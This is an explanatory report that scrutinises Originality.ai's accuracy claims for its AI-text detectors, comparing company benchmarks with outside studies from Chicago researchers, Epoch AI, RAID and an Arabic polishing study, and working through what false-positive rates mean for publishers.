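The documents come from OpAI-Bench, a dataset introduced in Bsharat and colleagues' *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026). It contains human-written documents that AI revised step by step, along with each intermediate version. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas, reports that the dataset has 4,145 human drafts, each with eight successive AI edits. By the eighth edit, AI has written almost every word of the document.

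Originality.ai kept only the documents it defined as mixed, so a program that labeled everything "mixed" would have scored 100%. The dataset also contains the untouched drafts and the nearly complete AI rewrites, so the company could have checked how often 5.0 labels those as mixed, but it didn't report such a check. This omission is important for publishers because even a Mixed Writing label on a purely human article accuses the writer of using AI.

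The selection also favours 5.0 because it uses that model's own limits of 10% and 80%. Pangram has no reason to use the same limits and might count a document with 12% AI text as human. The difference in limits probably explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since Pangram labelled more than three quarters of the documents human. Originality.ai doesn't say how many of the 1,000 were close to the lower limit.

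The test also doesn't check the accuracy of the percentage that 5.0 reports. If AI wrote 15% of an article and 5.0 returns a score of 75%, the test still counts the answer as correct because the label is Mixed Writing. An editor who allows a little AI text needs an accurate percentage, but the launch post doesn't include its typical error.

### Other languages and code

For languages other than English, the company tested the detector on 30,000 texts, with 500 human and 500 AI texts in each of 30 languages. It describes the test as adversarial, meaning deliberately difficult. The F1 score was 92.01% for 5.0 and 93.07% for 5.0 Max. 5.0 Max did better than 5.0 in 29 languages and equally well in Hindi.

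An F1 score doesn't distinguish between false positives and missed AI texts. In an evenly split test, 92.01% could mean that the detector made no false positives and caught 85% of AI texts, or that it missed 8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 8% of human ones. Whatever the mix of errors, accuracy on such a test must be between about 91% and 93%, well below the 99% headline figure. The company says that the false positive rate has "significantly improved" but doesn't give the rate. The old multilingual model's 97.8% came from a different test, so 5.0's lower score doesn't show that it is worse.

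The code test used only 150 human samples and 150 AI samples in seven programming languages. The detector caught 113 of the AI samples, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. The company calls the results promising but weaker than those for long prose. It doesn't say whether it tested 5.0 or 5.0 Max.

A detector that makes no errors in 150 samples could still have a false positive rate above zero. If it flags 2% of human-written code, it has a 98% chance of passing any one sample and about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of passing all 150. Statisticians often use the false positive rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit, which is roughly three divided by the sample size. The limit is 2% for 150 samples, 0.75% for the 400 human texts from Chicago, and 0.06% for the 5,000 ELLIPSE essays.

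### "Most accurate" in third-party studies

Originality.ai also cites other people's research to call its detector the most accurate. In April 2026, its homepage had a chart of six studies in which the detector came first or tied for first. For one study, a comparison of 16 detectors, the chart showed only the results for papers written by GPT-4, on which Originality.ai, Copyleaks and Turnitin all scored 100%. Leaving out the human-written papers, on which Originality.ai scored 95%, helped its ranking.

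By November 2026, *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* had a table of 18 studies that the company attributes to third parties and describes as showing its detector to be the most accurate. Most of the figures in the accuracy column are above 90%, but they range from 83% and 85% to 100%, and they measure different things:

- The 83% is recall on AI texts in a comparison with Turnitin.
- The 85% is the detection rate in RAID, a large public benchmark, at a threshold that allows 5% false positives.
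- One 97.6% is an AUC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one.
- One 96.6% is an average AI score, which isn't a measure of correct answers at all.
- One 100% covers only the AI texts in a Spanish study, where the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the human texts.

Two of the 18 rows report tests that the company ran itself. *AI Detection Accuracy Studies* lists them as "study extensions", in which Originality.ai applied its detector to data from a published paper. One of the papers appeared in the journal PeerJ Computer Science and covered GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT. The company later ran its Lite and Turbo models on that paper's data and announced the results, which the peer reviewers had not seen, as *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*.

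Another row is a review of earlier research, so some studies may be counted twice. In a dentistry study, GPTZero classified 119 of 120 papers correctly and Originality.ai 117. In a study of Arabic articles, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of the human texts, but the accuracy column shows only its 96% accuracy, the best of the commercial detectors.

The table omits two evaluations, one from the University of Chicago and one from Epoch AI, in which Pangram did better than Originality.ai. The company knew of both, since it had used texts from them to test version 5.0 a month earlier. Because the table leaves out these less favourable results, it can show that the detector has often done well, but not that it is the best.

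The outside studies also predate the current models. The newest in the table appeared in August 2026, two months before 5.0. *AI Detection Accuracy Studies* mentions that many of the tests used older versions. Its title calls it a meta-analysis, which would normally combine the results statistically, but the page only summarises the studies one by one.

### A single number without context

Originality.ai warns customers in *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* that a single number for a detector's effectiveness is "useless" without further context. On the same page, it says that 5.0 and 5.0 Max each have "99%+ accuracy" and links to the launch post, which gives the context. The release history doesn't describe the texts behind most of the older figures.

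To support its warning, the company cites a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against a competitor in 2025. Workado, formerly Content at Scale, had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. When the FTC announced the case, it said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, explains where the two numbers came from. Students in Norway, not Workado, built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT, and published it for free. Workado took its 98.3% from the students' results on academic text, but it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and ran no tests of its own on that kind of text.

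The 53% figure is recall rather than accuracy. The students' model caught 53.2% of the non-academic AI-written texts. Its best accuracy on a mix of non-academic human and AI texts was 74.5%, still far below the advertised figure. The FTC blurred the distinction in its announcement, which Originality.ai quotes on a page that explains how recall differs from accuracy.

The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. It bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim.

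The order binds only Workado. Originality.ai is in a much better position because it builds its own detector and has published sample sizes, weak results and several of the caveats above for 5.0. But Workado's 98.3% was also a real test result, and the problem was that the test used a different kind of writing. Almost 98% of the human texts in the 5.0 benchmarks are student work, so a content agency can't assume it will see the same rate of one false flag in 2,300 on blog posts and product reviews.

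## What outside tests found

Outside researchers have tested the detector on fiction, news, blog posts and reviews, which make up little of the company's own benchmarks. Most tested the Turbo model or didn't name a version, and nearly all the results predate version 5.0.

### Missed AI text and the threshold

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago researchers Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content. The researchers then ran all the texts through Turbo and two competitors, counting a score of at least 50 out of 100 as AI.

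| | Turbo | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0.11% | 0% | 0.71% |
| GPT-4.1 passages missed | 16.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 passages missed | 37.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 passages missed | 18.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash passages missed | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Turbo flagged only about two of the human passages as AI-written, but it missed more than a third of the text from Claude Opus 4, then one of the best models available.

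Yet when one novel passage by Opus 4 and one by a person were chosen at random, Turbo gave the AI passage the higher score 99.99% of the time. But the AI passages scored only 42 points higher on average. Since nearly all the human passages scored close to zero, many of the AI passages must have scored well below 50.

Suppose three human excerpts score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and three AI excerpts score 2, 30 and 95. A threshold of 50 catches only one of the AI excerpts, while a threshold of 1 catches all three and still flags no human writing.

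Jabarian and Imas therefore also fitted a threshold to each genre, choosing the one that gave the largest gap between the shares of AI and human texts flagged. Turbo's fitted threshold was 72 for résumés, 1.1 for blog posts and 0.3 for novels. With these thresholds, Turbo missed at most 0.6% of the novel passages from any of the four models and wrongly flagged 0.25% of the human ones. Its worst results were on restaurant reviews, where it missed up to 4.5% of a model's reviews and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the human ones.

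These are best-case figures, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same texts they used to measure the errors. An agency would need its own collection of articles of known origin to find the right threshold for each genre. Without such a collection, an editor who saw a score of 2 would surely have passed the article.

The study also set a "policy cap", a limit on each detector's false positives. At a threshold of 50, Turbo flagged far fewer human passages than a 0.5% cap allowed, so it could use a lower threshold. Its miss rate then fell to 7.2% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for Opus 4, 9.6% for Sonnet 4 and 0.8% for Gemini. Under the same cap, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the passages from each model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 10 to 90, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing, which meant missing every AI passage.

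### False positives, mostly in fiction

Epoch AI tested a later version, Turbo 3.0.2, in 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 well-known writers, five from each, and were divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All the passages date from before 2022, so a chatbot almost certainly didn't write any of them.

Turbo flagged 19 of the 495, or 3.8%. At the advertised rate of 1.5%, it should have flagged about seven. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* calls Turbo's rate "troublingly high", but it varied greatly by genre:

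| Genre | Human passages flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 16 of 165 | 9.7% |
| Blogs | 2 of 165 | 1.2% |
| Scientific writing | 1 of 165 | 0.6% |

Outside fiction, Turbo did slightly better than advertised. The fiction rate is less certain than the number of passages suggests, because a few authors with an unusual style could have written most of the 16 flagged passages.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compared human texts with the output of eight open models, also found that Originality.ai was less accurate on fiction. The detector classified 99.4% of the news articles correctly but only 71.6% of the short stories, which came from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers found that it tended to label text as AI, which raised both its detection rate and its false positives. They don't say which version they tested.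 Originality.ai, Pangram and GPTZero all supplied free credits for the research.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, got better results with non-fiction. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), it scanned ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Originality.ai scored eight of them at 0% and two at 1%, while another detector, ZeroGPT, scored the Guild's obituary of Joan Didion at 66%. This is encouraging, but ten articles are too few to establish a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human articles would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

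### Imitation and evasion

Epoch AI also had three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write 297 passages from short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Turbo identified all but one as AI-written.

Turbo did much worse when the models imitated a particular author. Each model was given five of the author's real passages and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject it selected. Turbo missed 53 of these 297 passages (18%), compared with 10% for Pangram and 11% for GPTZero. The competitors' figures count a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower them to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

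The blog results matter most for web publishers. Turbo missed 19% of the imitated blog passages, while Pangram missed 4% and GPTZero 6%. When GPT-5.5 did the imitating, Turbo missed 11 of 33 passages. A freelancer could use the same method by giving a chatbot five of their old articles, without a humanizer or any technical skill.

In the available tests, Turbo did better against humanizers than against imitation, at least compared with GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer, and Turbo missed 2% to 21% of the results, depending on the genre and model. GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, and Pangram missed at most 5%. The low end of Turbo's range suggests that this test used the fitted thresholds, so an editor using a threshold of 50 would probably have missed more.

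In *RAID* (2024), an older benchmark by Dugan and colleagues, Originality.ai's detection rate varied widely with the kind of AI text. The benchmark contains more than six million texts, including deliberately altered ones, from 11 AI models. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written text, Originality.ai caught 85% of the unaltered AI text, the highest rate among 12 detectors. It caught 98% of the text from ChatGPT but only 58% of the text from the basic version of MPT, an open model.

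Some alterations made detection easier. Originality.ai caught 97% of paraphrased texts, which fits the company's early work on paraphrasing tools. But when the researchers replaced letters with lookalike characters, it caught only 9%. The tests used a detector from early 2024 and text from models that few people still use, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Why the two Turbo studies disagree

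The Chicago study found that Originality.ai's detector almost never flagged human writing as AI but missed a lot of AI text. In Epoch AI's test, the detector missed almost no AI text generated from plain prompts, but it had a 3.8% false positive rate.

An update may explain part of this. Jabarian and Imas published their paper in September 2025, the month Turbo 3.0.2 came out, so they probably tested its predecessor. If the newer version gave higher scores to borderline texts, it would catch more AI writing and flag more human writing, as in Epoch AI's results. However, the company said 3.0.2 would flag fewer human texts.

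The test texts also differed. The Chicago test used excerpts averaging 967 words from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Epoch AI used shorter passages by published short-fiction authors, taken from web archives. The AI models were about a year apart, and the prompts were different. Nobody ran both versions on the same texts, so it isn't possible to say how much of the reversal came from the detector.

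By the summer after the Chicago study, a fiction publisher would have been wrong to trust Turbo when it flagged text as AI-written and doubt it when it passed text as human, although that study alone supported doing so.

### Retests of 5.0

The company retested both sets of texts for *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max*. On Epoch AI's passages, the improvement over Turbo is large:

| Epoch AI's passages | Turbo 3.0.2, tested by Epoch AI | 5.0, tested by the company |
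|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 19 of 495 | 0 of 495 |
| AI passages missed | 54 of 594 | 4 of 594 |

The AI row combines text from plain prompts with imitations. Turbo missed 53 of the imitations, so 5.0 must have caught at least 49 more of them than Turbo.

Epoch AI had published these passages, along with the older model's results, before the company released 5.0, so this test repeated a known one. The result would be more convincing if an outside group got it again with new passages. Although none of the 165 stories were flagged, the true rate of flags in fiction could still be almost 2%.

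On the Chicago texts, 5.0 missed 2.3% of the AI passages, whereas Turbo missed an average of 19% across the four models at a threshold of 50. *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* covers only 400 of the 1,992 human passages and 1,600 of the 7,968 AI ones, and doesn't explain how the company chose them. If the company took a larger share of the résumés than of the novels, for example, the test would have been easier.

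There is little independent evidence on 5.0 apart from HumanizerBench's November results. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large independent test of how often 5.0 flags human writing as AI-generated.

### Human writing polished by AI

Two studies provide evidence on how detectors treat human writing that AI has edited. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025, PeerJ Computer Science) tested three detectors other than Originality.ai's on abstracts of academic papers. Originality.ai later ran the study's data through Lite and Turbo itself, so the favourable result for Lite is the company's own.

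Lite's accuracy was 98.61%, ahead of GPTZero at 98.15% and Turbo at 97.69%. The percentages in *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing* imply these errors:

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged (of 72) | AI abstracts missed (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2 | 1 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 4 |
| Turbo | 5 | 0 |

Lite beat GPTZero by a single abstract. A journal that wanted to avoid false accusations would have preferred GPTZero, which made none.

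The company also scanned human-written abstracts that AI had revised for readability. Turbo gave them an average score of 97%, compared with 82% from Lite and 38% from GPTZero. The company presents its high scores as "dominance" in the most challenging scenario. But a reader could not tell from a score of 97% whether AI had revised a person's abstract or written one from scratch.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on Arabic articles before and after slight polishing. Before polishing, Originality.ai reached 96% accuracy, the figure the company cites, and wrongly flagged 8% of human articles. The researchers had no API access and pasted in the articles by hand, so they used only 100 of their 400 human articles.

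They then asked ten AI models to polish the human articles, changing about 10% of each. For five of the ten models, Originality.ai flagged more than 70% of the polished articles as AI. The table shows some of the results and how much the wording of the original and polished versions overlaps. The overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions, divided by the number that appear in either.

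| Polishing model | Word overlap with the original | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 77% |
| Mistral | 65% | 88% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 61% | 24% |
| Gemma-3 | 45% | 88% |

Replacing one word in ten would leave an overlap of about 82%. Only Claude kept its changes that small, and the detector flagged 10% of the articles Claude polished, slightly more than the 8% it flagged before any polishing. Most of the other models rewrote much more than the researchers asked, so "slightly polished" understates how much they changed. The amount of rewriting doesn't fully explain the differences in flag rates, however. LLaMA-3 changed slightly more words than Mistral, yet the detector flagged 24% of its articles, compared with 88% of Mistral's.

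Originality.ai's results are identical for 10% and 25% polishing with all ten models, even though most of the models changed noticeably more words at 25%. The match may be a recording error, and it makes the exact percentages less reliable.

The company's press release, *Originality.ai Ranked 1 out of 18 AI Detectors*, says that detectors had "slight performance drops" on polished text and calls sensitivity to polishing "a Strength, Not a Flaw". In the study, however, the share of articles that Originality.ai correctly passed as human fell from 92% to 12% in the worst cases. Almohaimeed and colleagues call these misclassifications false accusations and urge the company to address them. The study tested 14 tools (ten chatbots and four commercial detectors), not the 18 in the press release's title.

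That sensitivity suits publishers who forbid any AI editing. For everyone else, the Mixed Writing label in version 5.0 could solve the problem, but only if the detector gives polished articles that label instead of Likely AI.

### How many flags an agency can trust

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 articles, of which AI wrote 100 and people wrote 900. To keep the example simple, assume that the detector catches all 100. The number of false flags then depends on the false positive rate:

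| False positive rate | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Epoch AI, blogs) | 11 | 90% |
| 1.5% (advertised for Turbo 3.0.2) | 14 | 88% |
| 3.8% (Epoch AI, overall) | 35 | 74% |
| 9.7% (Epoch AI, fiction) | 87 | 53% |

At the fiction rate, only slightly more than half of the flags would be right, because the agency has nine human articles for every AI one. This is true even though the detector passes more than 90% of human writing. At Epoch AI's overall rate, 35% of the flags would be right if AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 articles.

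Missed AI articles also reduce the share of flags that are correct. If all 100 AI articles imitated a writer's style, and Turbo caught 82 and missed 18, 70% of its flags would be correct at the overall false-positive rate.

Version 5.0 should do better. It flagged none of 495 passages, which is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag five or six of the 900 human articles, and about 95% of its flags would be right. The agency still couldn't tell from the score alone which five or six writers had been wrongly flagged.

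Originality.ai advises against disciplining students on a score alone, and its launch post for 5.0 describes a score as "a signal for review, not proof of authorship or misconduct". Dugan and colleagues go further and oppose any use of detectors for discipline or punishment until the field adopts better standards for testing them.

The Authors Guild applies the same principle to publishing contracts. It says publishers should disclose how they check for AI, give authors a fair chance to defend themselves, and never cancel a book solely because of a detector's result.
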